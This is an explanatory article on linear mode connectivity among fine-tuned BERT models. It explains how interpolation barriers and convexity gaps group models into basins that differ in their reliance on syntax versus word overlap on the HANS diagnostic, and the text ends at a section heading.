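# Linear mode connectivity and the generalization strategies of fine-tuned models

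## Fine-tuned models that agree on the test set and disagree elsewhere

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and two networks of the same design can be mixed by averaging their weights in any proportion. If every mixture performs about as well as the two originals, the pair is linearly connected, a property called linear mode connectivity. The early evidence came from image classifiers, where networks fine-tuned from a common starting point turned out to be connected. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found exceptions among text classifiers, where models without a connection tended to apply different rules of thumb to unfamiliar sentences.

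The finding bears on the older puzzle of why training the same model twice on the same data, with only the random seed changed, can produce two models that score similarly on the standard test but behave very differently on other inputs.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the loss surface

Developers usually train language models in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses a large body of general text. For BERT, a model Google released in 2018, pretraining consisted mostly of guessing hidden words. The second, fine-tuning, continues the training on a narrower task with labeled examples, such as deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. For such a task, the developer adds a small new layer, the classifier, on top of BERT to turn its internal representation of the text into a score for each label. Fine-tuning starts with BERT's pretrained weights and random weights for the classifier.

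A fine-tuning run has two sources of randomness, the classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples, and a single random seed sets both. Two runs with the same seed, data and settings should produce the same model, apart from variation caused by the hardware. Changing only the seed produces a different model, and the developer has no particular reason to prefer one to the other.

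Training reduces the loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the right answers. For a classifier, the loss is usually the average of −log *p* over the examples, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct label. An example adds almost nothing to the loss if the model is confident and right, and a lot if it is confident and wrong. Once the data are fixed, the loss depends only on the weights. A model can therefore be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each weight (about 110 million in the version of BERT discussed here), with the loss as the height of a landscape, called the loss surface, over that point. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly estimates the downhill direction from a small batch of examples and moves the weights a short step that way. All fine-tuning runs of BERT start at nearly the same point, since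 only the couple of thousand weights in the classifier differ, but they then move in different directions because they train on different batches.

Each dataset has its own loss surface. A model can have low loss on one set of sentences and high loss on another, and two models with the same loss on the first set can have very different losses on the second.

### Tests for shortcuts

Most of the evidence concerns natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence, the premise, implies the truth of another, the hypothesis. In an example from Juneja and colleagues, the premise "The dog scared the cat" entails the hypothesis "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". Models are usually trained on MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), which labels each example as entailment, contradiction or neutral. MNLI also has held-out examples from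 the same source as the training data. A test on such examples is called in-distribution, and a test on examples from a different source is called out-of-distribution.

A model can do well in-distribution with a crude rule, such as predicting entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. In the MNLI training data, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019, *Right for the Wrong Reasons*) found 2,158 examples that support this rule and 261 that contradict it. Even the 261 are weak evidence against the rule, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut about the word "not".

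To find out whether models had picked up such rules, the three researchers built a diagnostic set, meaning a test on which a particular shortcut gives wrong answers. They called it HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), and it targets three shortcuts:

- The lexical overlap heuristic accepts any hypothesis made of words from the premise. From "The doctor was paid by the actor" it wrongly gives "The doctor paid the actor".
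- The subsequence heuristic accepts any unbroken run of words from the premise. "The doctor near the actor danced" then yields "The actor danced".
- The constituent heuristic accepts any complete grammatical unit of the premise, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" becomes grounds for "The artist slept".

Each heuristic is a special case of the one above it, but HANS keeps their examples separate, so no lexical overlap example is also a subsequence example. Each heuristic has ten sentence templates, five where it gives the right answer and five where it fails, with 1,000 examples from each template. HANS merges contradiction and neutral into a single label, non-entailment, so random guessing scores 50%. A model that strictly follows a heuristic scores 100% on one half of the examples and 0% on the other. The most important subset below is HANS-LO, the lexical overlap examples in which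 the hypothesis does not follow from the premise. Higher accuracy on HANS-LO means a model relies less on word overlap.

Two other tasks have similar tests. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) asks whether two questions are paraphrases. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) introduced a diagnostic set for it, PAWS-QQP, made of pairs with nearly the same words in a different order, such as "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?". BERT fine-tuned on QQP scored over 90% on QQP and 33% on PAWS-QQP, close to what it would get by calling every pair a paraphrase. The other task is grammatical acceptability. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (Warstadt, Singh and Bowman, 2018) introduced the Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA), a set of sentences that linguists had marked as acceptable ("Betsy buttered the toast") or not ("Betsy buttered at the toast"). Its in-domain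 set comes from 17 publications and its out-of-domain set from six others, so a model does well on the out-of-domain set only if what it learned about grammar carries over to new sources.

### One hundred runs of the same recipe

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found that BERT fine-tuned on MNLI scored 0% on HANS sentences that merely swap subject and object, a possible sign that the model cannot tell who did what to whom. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how much such results depend on chance. They fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, for three passes through the data each, and varied only the classifier's initial weights and the order of the examples.

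The 100 models performed similarly on MNLI's 9,815 held-out examples. Accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, a difference of about 118 examples between the best and worst models. All 100 were right on 6,526 examples and all 100 were wrong on 526. Pairs of models gave the same label on 93.1% of examples on average, so a typical pair disagreed on nearly 700, several times more than the largest gap in their scores. This suggests that the models differ in ways their accuracy doesn't show.

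HANS pulled the models apart, though only in one place. Where the heuristics give the right answer, every model scored at least 93% in each of the three categories. Where the subsequence and constituent heuristics fail, every model did badly (1% to 14% and 3% to 24%). On HANS-LO, accuracy ran from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28%. The five constructions within it look like this:

| Construction | Example of a hypothesis that does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
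|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
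| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

With 1,000 examples behind each score, sampling noise cannot produce a spread from 0% to 66%, so the difference comes from the seed. Even the best models did not master English syntax, however. Chance is 50%, and they beat it only modestly on four constructions, while all hundred models failed on passives. The sentences in each row also come from one template with a small vocabulary, so the figures measure sensitivity to five particular constructions. Still, they show that models with similar MNLI scores can differ a good deal in their generalization strategy, the rule a model in effect follows on unfamiliar input.

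McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that the models disagree because the loss surface probably has many local minima, low points from which every small step leads uphill. If training is equally likely to reach any of them, the initial weights and the order of the data determine which one a run ends in. This was a conjecture, since they measured the models' behavior and not the shape of the loss surface. However, they published the weights of all 100 models, which let others examine the surface.

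### What later studies of seeds add

These experiments are dated, since BERT is tiny by current standards. Even RoBERTa, which has the same architecture but longer pretraining, does better. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) fine-tuned both models on MNLI with three seeds each in *UNMASK*, and RoBERTa averaged about 74% on all of HANS, some 22 points above BERT.

For *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the large version of RoBERTa with five seeds on 13 tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, two standard collections of language tests. They measured how much accuracy varied and how often two models gave the same answer. On QQP, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.07 percentage points and pairs of models agreed on 96% of answers. On MRPC, a smaller paraphrase task, the standard deviation was 0.93 points and agreement was 92%, much like the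 BERT models on MNLI. Accuracy varied far more on other tasks, with standard deviations of 12.8 points on COPA (which has 400 training examples), 12.2 on MultiRC and 18.2 on the SuperGLUE version of RTE (a small inference task).

The largest instability figures probably reflect runs that failed outright, which anyone who looks at the ordinary test score will notice and discard. On both RTE and MultiRC, recall (the share of positive cases that a model finds) had a standard deviation of about 38 points, roughly what one would get if one run in five never gave the positive answer. The GLUE version of RTE, with half the learning rate, varied by only 0.47 points. Zhou and colleagues left out MNLI and used no out-of-distribution test, so they did not test whether equally accurate fine-tuned RoBERTa models disagree on unfamiliar sentences. Their study does confirm that individual answers can change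 from run to run while the overall score stays stable.

Generative models show seed effects too. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the harmfulness score of a one-billion-parameter Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five seeds, the widest spread in the experiment. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), changing only the seed moved scores by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-item benchmark. That project used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the pretrained ones unchanged. Neither study limited its comparison to models with similar scores on a standard test, as the BERT experiment in effect did, so the results show that seeds matter but not that a standard test would miss the difference.

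### Choosing among candidates

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models with equally good in-distribution performance. Let *P* be the distribution of the training data and *R*(*f*) = E[ℓ(*f*(*X*), *Y*)] the expected loss of a model *f* on examples (*X*, *Y*) from *P*. A held-out test set from the same source estimates only *R*(*f*). If many models have nearly the lowest possible *R*, they all pass the test, and which one the developer gets is arbitrary.

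This differs from the more familiar problem of training data that favor a shortcut, which alone should give identically trained models the same defect. Both problems seem to affect the BERT results. The lopsided count of 2,158 to 261 may well explain why the average on HANS-LO is so far below chance, but it cannot explain why one model scores 5% and another 55%.

The standard test gives almost no help in choosing which of these fine-tuned models to use, and low loss may not help either. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 small models, differing only in their seed, on an artificial task about the positions of cities. Final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, yet after fine-tuning, accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of cities ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among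 the 15 that generalized best, about as many as would be expected by chance. Accuracy on familiar combinations was also a poor predictor. In most cases the fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, so the BERT experiment, which held pretraining fixed, may understate how much candidate models can differ.

A diagnostic set solves the problem for tasks that have one. HANS exists because researchers had guessed which shortcuts to look for, and for most tasks nobody has done that work. Choosing a model also requires several fine-tuned candidates, which take compute to produce. Juneja and colleagues spent around 500 GPU-hours fine-tuning 100 BERT models on QQP, which is manageable. For large language models, the compute required is often prohibitive, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) cites it as the reason comparisons across several seeds are rare.

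The developer also has each candidate's weights. If McCoy, Min and Linzen were right that different runs settle in different low regions of the loss surface, then the location of a model's weights might indicate which strategy it follows, which its test score does not. The developer could then get this information from ordinary data, without first guessing the shortcut.

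## How interpolation shows whether two models share a basin

Interpolation is a way to compare two models even though nobody can read a model's rules of thumb directly from its 110 million weights. Juneja and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned BERT models by moving in small steps along the straight line from one set of weights to the other and measuring the loss at each step. If the loss stays low all the way, both models probably lie in the same basin of the loss surface. If it rises and then falls again, a ridge of higher loss separates them.

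### From two sets of weights to a curve

Weight interpolation mixes two models number by number. If *A* and *B* are the two lists of weights, the mixture at α is

*M*(α) = α*A* + (1 − α)*B*, with α between 0 and 1.

Suppose a weight is 0.2 in *A* and 0.6 in *B*. At α = 0.25, that weight in the mixture is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.5. At α = 1 the mixture is *A*, and at α = 0 it is *B*. Each mixture in between is a complete network of the same design and can classify sentences without further training.

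Interpolating between the weights of two good models doesn't necessarily produce a good model, because averaging weights is different from averaging predictions. For example, a toy network with two weights, *u* and *v*, might turn an input *x* into *u* × *v* × *x*. It returns *x* when both weights are 1 and also when both are −1, so averaging the two versions' predictions still gives *x*. But averaging their weights sets both to 0, and the network then returns 0 for every input. Interpolation can fail similarly in real networks, which multiply and transform their weights through many layers.

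For each pair of models, the measurement has four steps:

1. Draw 512 random examples from the in-distribution validation set.
2. Build the eleven mixtures at α = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.
3. Compute the average loss of each mixture on the same 512 examples.
4. Plot the eleven losses against α.

Using the same examples throughout makes the losses comparable. An unusually hard sample would raise the whole curve, including its ends, and leave its shape mostly unchanged. Juneja and colleagues repeated the MNLI experiment with only 256 examples and got the same groups of models. Interpolating between all pairs in a set of 100 models took 114 GPU-hours, less than a quarter of the GPU time used to fine-tune the 100 QQP models.

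Each dataset has its own loss surface, so two models can be connected on MNLI but separated on HANS, or the other way round. Unless stated otherwise, the curves discussed here use in-distribution data.

### Barrier height

Linear mode connectivity requires that loss not rise above a set tolerance along the line, which leaves open what to measure the rise from. Juneja and colleagues took their formula from Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*. With *L* for the loss, the barrier height is

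BH(*A*, *B*) = the maximum over α of { *L*(*M*(α)) − [α*L*(*A*) + (1 − α)*L*(*B*)] }.

The part in square brackets is the weighted average of the losses at the two ends, which plots as a straight line from one end of the curve to the other. So the barrier height is the furthest the curve rises above that line. It cannot be negative, because the curve and the line meet at both ends.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses an earlier definition, which subtracts the average of the two end losses from the peak loss. The older and newer definitions agree if the end losses are equal. If they are 0.2 and 0.4 and the loss climbs evenly from one to the other, the older definition gives a barrier of 0.1, although the path has no bump, and the newer one gives 0. A recent survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song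 and Zheng, 2026), defines the barrier as the rise above the higher of the two end losses. That also gives 0 for the even climb, but it would miss any bump that stays below 0.4. The choice of definition matters little for models with nearly equal losses, but barrier figures from different studies aren't always comparable.

Papers also differ in how many points they evaluate along the path between two models. Frankle and colleagues used 30 values of α, while Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, used 11. Entezari and colleagues evaluated only the midpoint, because they found that this changed the barrier by less than 0.0001 in their networks. This shortcut is reasonable for a curve with a single central hump, but some curves have other shapes.

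### Convexity gap

Suppose that five mixtures of two models have the following losses.

| α | Loss | Line between the end losses | Loss minus line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.495 | −0.095 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.490 | −0.030 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.485 | −0.065 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.480 | 0 |

No point on the curve lies above the line, so the barrier height is 0. But the curve still has a hump in the middle, where loss falls to 0.40, rises to 0.46, falls to 0.42 and rises again.

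The convexity gap, which Juneja and colleagues introduced, picks up this hump. It is the largest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

CG(*A*, *B*) = the maximum over β and γ of BH(*M*(β), *M*(γ)), with β and γ between 0 and 1.

In the example, the stretch from α = 0.25 to α = 0.75 has end losses of 0.40 and 0.42, so the line between them passes through 0.41 at the midpoint. The measured loss there is 0.46, which gives a barrier of 0.05. The barrier is 0.033 from 0.25 to 1 and about 0.013 from 0 to 0.75, and the other stretches have none. The convexity gap on this grid is the largest barrier, 0.05. Adding points to the grid might reveal a larger gap but never a smaller one, since all the old stretches would remain. The calculation uses only losses already measured, so it needs no further runs of the model.

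The barrier height is more useful to someone who wants to average the two models. In the example it is 0, because every mixture on the grid has a loss no higher than the straight line between the two models' losses. The convexity gap describes the shape of the loss along the path between the models. Both models sit partway up the outer slopes of two hollows, with low points of 0.40 and 0.42, and going downhill along the path from each model leads to a different hollow. Juneja and colleagues wanted to know whether two models have a straight downhill path to the same low points, which the barrier height can miss when training has stopped short of the bottom. If both models are already at the bottom of their hollows, the two measures give similar answers. The gap is never smaller than the barrier height, because the whole path counts as one of the stretches over which the gap is measured.

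*BUMP* (2026) reports curves like this. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers from separate random starting points, reordered the neurons in one member of each pair to match the other, and interpolated between them. In the widest networks of the main experiment, moving a tenth of the way from one model toward its partner raised test accuracy by 0.18 percentage points on average, and accuracy then fell toward the middle. Without the reordering, the same step lowered accuracy slightly. The gains are small, and they are in accuracy rather than loss, but the curve has the same shape as the one in the worked example, flipped vertically.

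The convexity gap is more sensitive to noise than the barrier height. Eleven points give 45 stretches with at least one point inside, and the gap is the largest barrier height on any of them, so a little noise anywhere on the curve can make it positive. A tiny gap is therefore weak evidence of a ridge. Comparing the gap with those of other model pairs is more informative.

### What counts as a basin

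Two models without a barrier seem to share a basin, but a basin is a region, and a line is only a thin slice of it. Juneja and colleagues define an ε-convex basin as a convex set *S* of weights (one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points) with the following property. For any points *w*₁, …, *w*ₙ in *S*, and any proportions α₁, …, αₙ that are not negative and add up to 1,

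*L*(α₁*w*₁ + … + αₙ*w*ₙ) ≤ ε + α₁*L*(*w*₁) + … + αₙ*L*(*w*ₙ).

The condition requires that the loss of any mixture be at most ε above the weighted average of its ingredients' losses. With ε = 0, the loss is convex on *S*, so it can be flat or curve upward like a bowl, but it has no hills. A larger ε allows small bumps. Because the condition only restricts the shape of the loss, a flat plateau of high loss would also satisfy it, but in practice the low losses of the trained models rule that out.

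An ε-convex basin cannot contain two models with a convexity gap above ε. Take any two models in *S*. Since *S* is convex, the whole line between them lies in *S*. Choose any two points *u* and *v* on that line, and apply the inequality to just those two:

*L*(α*u* + (1 − α)*v*) − [α*L*(*u*) + (1 − α)*L*(*v*)] ≤ ε for every α.

The largest value of the left-hand side is the barrier height between *u* and *v*, so no stretch of the line has a barrier above ε. The convexity gap is the largest of these barriers, so it cannot exceed ε. A measured gap above ε therefore rules out a shared basin with tolerance ε. In the worked example, no basin with a tolerance below 0.05 contains both models.

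The reverse doesn't hold. Imagine three models at the corners of a triangle, with *a*, *b* and *c* as their proportions in a mixture, and suppose the loss inside the triangle is

*L* = 0.30 + 8.1 × *a* × *b* × *c*.

On each edge of the triangle, one model's proportion is 0, so the loss is exactly 0.30, and all three pairs have a barrier height and a convexity gap of 0. But an equal mixture of the three models (*a* = *b* = *c* = 1/3) has a loss of 0.30 + 8.1/27 = 0.60, twice that of any one of them. Interpolating between pairs misses this higher loss because it only covers the edges.

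Juneja and colleagues found a similar effect in real models when they mapped the loss on flat planes, each passing through three fine-tuned BERT models. When the models came from different groups, the plane had a large central barrier that cut into the edges. When they came from a single group, the loss also rose in the middle, but less. So even when every pair in a group is connected, a three-way average can be worse than any two-way average.

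In other networks, the loss has been low in the middle. *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks* (Yunis, Patel and colleagues, 2022) found a whole region of low loss spanned by the end points of several training runs, which is much stronger evidence of a shared basin than a set of connected pairs. *Mode Combinability* (2023) mapped mixtures of three very wide image classifiers, again after matching their neurons, and in one example the best mixture lay inside the triangle formed by the three. The loss in the middle therefore has to be measured. Kwok and colleagues treat two networks without a barrier as sharing a basin, but they note that the absence of a barrier is only a necessary condition for a convex region, and that inferring such a region from it takes an extra assumption.

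### From pairwise gaps to groups

A set of 100 models has 4,950 pairs. Their convexity gaps can be arranged in a symmetric table with a row and a column for each model and zeros on the diagonal. If the models occupy separate basins, grouping them by basin in the rows and columns produces square blocks of small gaps, with larger gaps elsewhere.

Putting two models in the same group whenever their gap is below some threshold can lead to contradictions. Suppose a valley is L-shaped, with model *A* at one end, *B* in the corner and *C* at the other end. The lines from *A* to *B* and from *B* to *C* stay on the valley floor, but the line from *A* to *C* crosses the high ground inside the bend. The threshold rule then groups *B* with both *A* and *C*, but doesn't group *A* with *C*.

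Juneja and colleagues used spectral clustering, which takes all the gaps into account at once. In its standard form it works roughly as follows.

The first step turns each gap *g* into a similarity *s*, for example with *s* = exp(−*g*²/2σ²). The similarity is 1 when the gap is 0 and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. σ sets how large the gap must be for two models to count as dissimilar.

Next, the method gives every model *i* a coordinate *x*ᵢ, chosen to minimize the sum of *s*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ)² over all pairs. A large distance between two models adds much more to the sum if they are similar than if they are dissimilar. Giving every model the same coordinate would make the sum 0 without telling us anything about the models, so the method rules this out by requiring the coordinates to add up to 0 and their squares to add up to a fixed total.

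In an example with four models, *P*, *Q*, *R* and *T*, the similarity is 0.9 between *P* and *Q* and between *R* and *T*, and 0.1 for every other pair. Each pair adds its similarity times the squared difference between its coordinates to the sum. If *P* and *Q* get a coordinate of 1 and *R* and *T* get −1, the split separates only dissimilar models, and the sum is 4 × 0.1 × 2² = 1.6. If *P* and *R* get 1 and *Q* and *T* get −1, the split separates both similar pairs, and the sum rises to 8. The sum is therefore smaller when similar models are grouped together.

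For a large table, a computer finds the best coordinates as an eigenvector of a matrix built from the similarities. The method is named after the matrix's spectrum, which is its set of eigenvalues. If one coordinate per model is not enough, further eigenvectors supply more. A clustering algorithm such as k-means then groups the models. It assigns each model to the nearest of *k* centers, moves each center to the average position of its members, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

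Juneja and colleagues also used the coordinates to measure how firmly each model belongs to its group, taking its distance to one center minus its distance to the other. They compared this difference with accuracy on HANS-LO. They also tried grouping models by barrier height, but those groups matched behavior less well.

The user chooses *k* in k-means, and setting *k* = 2 produces two groups whether or not the data contain two. It split a set of fine-tuned RoBERTa models into two groups even though their table of gaps showed no clear blocks. The table is therefore better evidence of separate basins than the clusters are. But even a clear block in the table doesn't prove that the models form an ε-convex basin, because the table covers only pairs, and averaging the weights of three or more models could still give a high loss.

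### Why researchers expected a single basin

Two studies of image classifiers gave researchers good reason to expect that models fine-tuned from one checkpoint would all be connected.

Frankle and colleagues asked at what point in training the remaining randomness stops affecting where a network ends up. They trained a network for *k* steps, made two copies, and finished training each with a different order of examples and different random image alterations. Then they interpolated between the finished copies and subtracted the average error of the two ends from the highest error on the line. They averaged this difference over nine combinations of starting weights and data order, and counted the copies as connected if the average was below 2 percentage points.

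With *k* = 0, the copies share only their random starting weights. Error on the line between them rose to the level of random guessing in every network except the smallest, a classifier of handwritten digits. Copies that separated a little later were connected. On the small-image dataset CIFAR-10, sharing the first 3% of training was enough for ResNet-20, and 1.5% was enough for VGG-16. ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet, needed about 20%. Copies that separate later also have less time left to drift apart, so the researchers repeated the test on the two CIFAR-10 networks and gave every copy a full-length training run after the split. The results were indistinguishable from the first test, which suggests that connectivity depended on the state of the network at the split rather than on the training time left.

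This experiment is an imperfect analogy for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning runs share all of pretraining, far more than 20% of a run, which suggests that they would be connected too. But the copies in this experiment continued with the same task, while fine-tuning switches to a new one, with a new loss surface and a classifier that starts from random weights.

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it separately on chest X-rays and on photographs, clip art and quick sketches of everyday objects. They also trained the same architecture on each task from random weights. They generally found no barrier on the line between two fine-tuned models, and some mixtures did slightly better than either end. Models trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, which shrank only slightly when both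 runs started from the same random weights. Mixtures of fine-tuned models still performed well when the two had trained on different kinds of picture. On clip art, for instance, performance rose in the middle of the line between a model trained on clip art and one trained on photographs.

The three researchers also measured the distance between models. On clip art, two fine-tuned models were 178 apart, compared with 822 for two models trained from scratch. The short distance between fine-tuned models helps explain why there is no barrier between them. Song and Zheng point out that if the slope of the loss changes by at most *K* per unit of distance, the loss at the midpoint can exceed the average loss of the two models by at most *K*/8 times the squared distance between them. This bound weakens as *K* grows, so distance alone doesn't determine whether there is a barrier. On the chest X-rays,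 the corresponding distances were fairly similar, at 200 and 255, but only the models trained from scratch had a barrier.

Neyshabur and colleagues use a stricter definition of a basin than ε-convexity. They define it as a convex region in which the loss stays close to its average and outside which the loss rises. A steep bowl is perfectly convex but doesn't qualify, because its loss varies too much. On the three image datasets of everyday objects, the pairs of fine-tuned models met this definition, with test error varying by about half a percentage point or less on average. The researchers checked only the straight line through each pair, extended beyond both ends, so the result doesn't cover mixtures with a third model. They also studied only images, and they warn that transfer learning for text has a different character.

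Later authors have not always kept to that limit. Song and Zheng write that models fine-tuned from a shared starting point tend to lie in the same basin, which allows for exceptions, but *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) states the experimental finding as a theorem and derives from it that any two models fine-tuned from one checkpoint are linearly connected. The BERT models are a counterexample. The derivation also assumes that the basin is approximately convex around the models, which an interpolation experiment can test.

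## Two basins among BERT models: syntax and word overlap

Juneja and colleagues looked for barriers in three sets of fine-tuned BERT models. For natural language inference, they used the 100 MNLI models that McCoy and colleagues had published. They fine-tuned another 100 models on the paraphrase task QQP, with three passes through the data, and 48 on the acceptability task CoLA, with six passes. The models in each set differ only in their random seed.

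### Barriers between the best and worst MNLI models

The first experiment used the five MNLI models with the highest accuracy on HANS-LO and the five with the lowest, which gives ten pairs among the best, ten among the worst and 25 mixed pairs. Loss on MNLI validation examples stayed low between two of the best models or two of the worst. It rose to a peak between one of the best and one of the worst, and the mixtures near the peak were also less accurate on MNLI.

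The best BERT models were connected to one another, and so were the worst. This suggests that the worst models share one solution rather than failing in different ways. Earlier studies of image classifiers had linked connectivity to good performance, which implied that the worst models would not be connected.

Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gap for all 4,950 pairs of models, because ten models from the two extremes can't show whether the other 90 also fall into two groups. With the models sorted by HANS-LO accuracy, the table of gaps had visible blocks. The largest gaps were around 0.16. Since the loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct label, a rise of 0.16 lowers the geometric mean of *p* by about 15%.

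Spectral clustering then split the models into a group of 88 and a group of 12, using only their loss on MNLI. The larger group averages 84.4% on MNLI and the smaller one 83.9%, but on HANS-LO they average 30.1% and 9.6%. That HANS-LO difference is roughly 14 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The best of the 12 models gets only about 16% on HANS-LO.

Neither group does well on HANS-LO. Even in the better group, the average model scores below the 50% expected from guessing. Juneja and colleagues call the high scorers "generalizing" models, but they generalize only in comparison with the others. The low scores are also specific to this model. In *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (2022), RoBERTa-large reached a median accuracy of 96% on this part of HANS.

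Knowing which basin a model belongs to explains only about 29% of the variation in HANS-LO accuracy among the 100 models. This estimate comes from the published group sizes, averages and standard deviations, which give a variance between the groups of 0.88 × 0.12 × 0.205² ≈ 0.0044 and a total variance of about 0.0152. Most of the remaining variation is within the larger group, where the standard deviation is 11 percentage points and the best model reaches 55%. Models in the smaller basin almost certainly rely heavily on word overlap, and some in the larger basin may too. The change is also gradual, since models in the larger group that are near the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller one.

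### Why the difference looks like syntax

Juneja and colleagues describe the larger basin as syntax-aware and the smaller one as syntax-unaware. They say models in the smaller basin treat a sentence as a bag of words, an unordered collection, so "The dog scared the cat" and "The cat scared the dog" are equivalent.

The main evidence is that the ranking reverses on the HANS examples where the constituent heuristic gives the wrong answer. Under this heuristic, a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. When Juneja and colleagues sorted their table of gaps by accuracy on those examples, the most accurate models tended to belong to the smaller group, which does worse on HANS-LO.

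Their explanation is that the constituent heuristic itself requires some knowledge of syntax. Consider the premise "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and the hypothesis "The senators ran". A model that accepts the hypothesis because it is a complete clause must be able to recognize clauses. A model that lacks this ability cannot follow the heuristic, so it avoids the errors that the heuristic causes. On this reading, a higher constituent score is a sign that a model lacks knowledge of syntax, and models in the larger basin use a more sophisticated heuristic that still gives wrong answers.

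The explanation is incomplete, because a strict word-overlap rule would also accept "The senators ran", whose words all occur in the premise. The smaller group may answer "entailment" less often when the premise contains words that the hypothesis lacks, such as "unless", which a model can detect even if it ignores word order. The results of McCoy and colleagues partly fit this idea. Most of the variation on constituent examples comes from clauses introduced by words such as "unless", where accuracy ranged from 14% to 70%, and clauses after verbs such as "said", where it ranged from 2% to 42%. But when the clause was one half of an "or" sentence, no model scored above 3%. In subject-object swaps, the premise and hypothesis contain exactly the same words, so a pure bag-of-words model could not tell the swap from a repetition of the premise and would have to answer "entailment". This account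 remains a conjecture, since Juneja and colleagues did not break down the two groups' scores by construction.

Juneja and colleagues reject the idea that the larger group is sensitive only to the position of words and not to grammar. Such models should tend to follow the subsequence heuristic, which accepts any unbroken run of words, and so should do worse than the others on examples where it fails. But the low scorers on those examples tended to be in the smaller basin, although the groups separated less clearly than on the other two heuristics. The test is not strong, because every model scored between 1% and 14% on these examples, which leaves little room for a difference.

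### Paraphrases and acceptability judgments

For QQP and its diagnostic set PAWS-QQP, Juneja and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted paraphrases that are real) and recall (the share of real paraphrases that the model finds). For CoLA, they report the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for answers unrelated to the correct ones. The last column of the table shows the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation of the larger group.

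| Training task | Test | Larger group, mean (SD) | Smaller group, mean (SD) | Difference in SDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI (accuracy) | 0.844 (0.002) | 0.839 (0.002) | 2.50 |
| MNLI | HANS-LO (accuracy) | 0.301 (0.110) | 0.096 (0.033) | 1.86 |
| QQP | QQP (F1) | 0.879 (0.001) | 0.872 (0.002) | 7.00 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP (F1) | 0.436 (0.005) | 0.424 (0.004) | 2.40 |
| CoLA | In-distribution (MCC) | 0.601 (0.017) | 0.600 (one model) | 0.06 |
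| CoLA | Out-of-distribution (MCC) | 0.537 (0.015) | 0.576 (one model) | −2.60 |

The QQP models also formed clear groups, with convexity gaps of up to about 0.35, roughly twice the largest gap on MNLI. But these groups differed little in behavior, averaging 0.436 and 0.424 on PAWS-QQP, while the MNLI groups differed by 20 points on HANS-LO.

Both groups also score poorly on PAWS-QQP. Only about 30% of the pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would have a precision of about 0.3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of about 0.46, which is higher than either group's average. The QQP result therefore shows that two basins can exist on a second task, but it is weak evidence that they correspond to two distinct ways of handling word order.

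On CoLA, one of the 48 models accounted for all the substantial convexity gaps, so the clustering put it in a group by itself. It had the highest out-of-distribution score but an average in-distribution score. An isolated model therefore doesn't necessarily generalize worse, even though the smaller group does on MNLI.

A single model is weak evidence. If isolation had nothing to do with generalization, the isolated model would still have a 1 in 48 chance, about 2%, of ranking first. Ranking last would presumably also have counted as a link, which doubles the chance to about 4%. The training script is another reason for doubt. Juneja and colleagues switched to a different script for CoLA because the new script's default settings produced larger barriers. The new script varied only the order of the data, not the classifier's starting weights. They acknowledge that whether a second group appears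 in such a small set is probably a matter of luck.

### Which measurements predict HANS-LO accuracy

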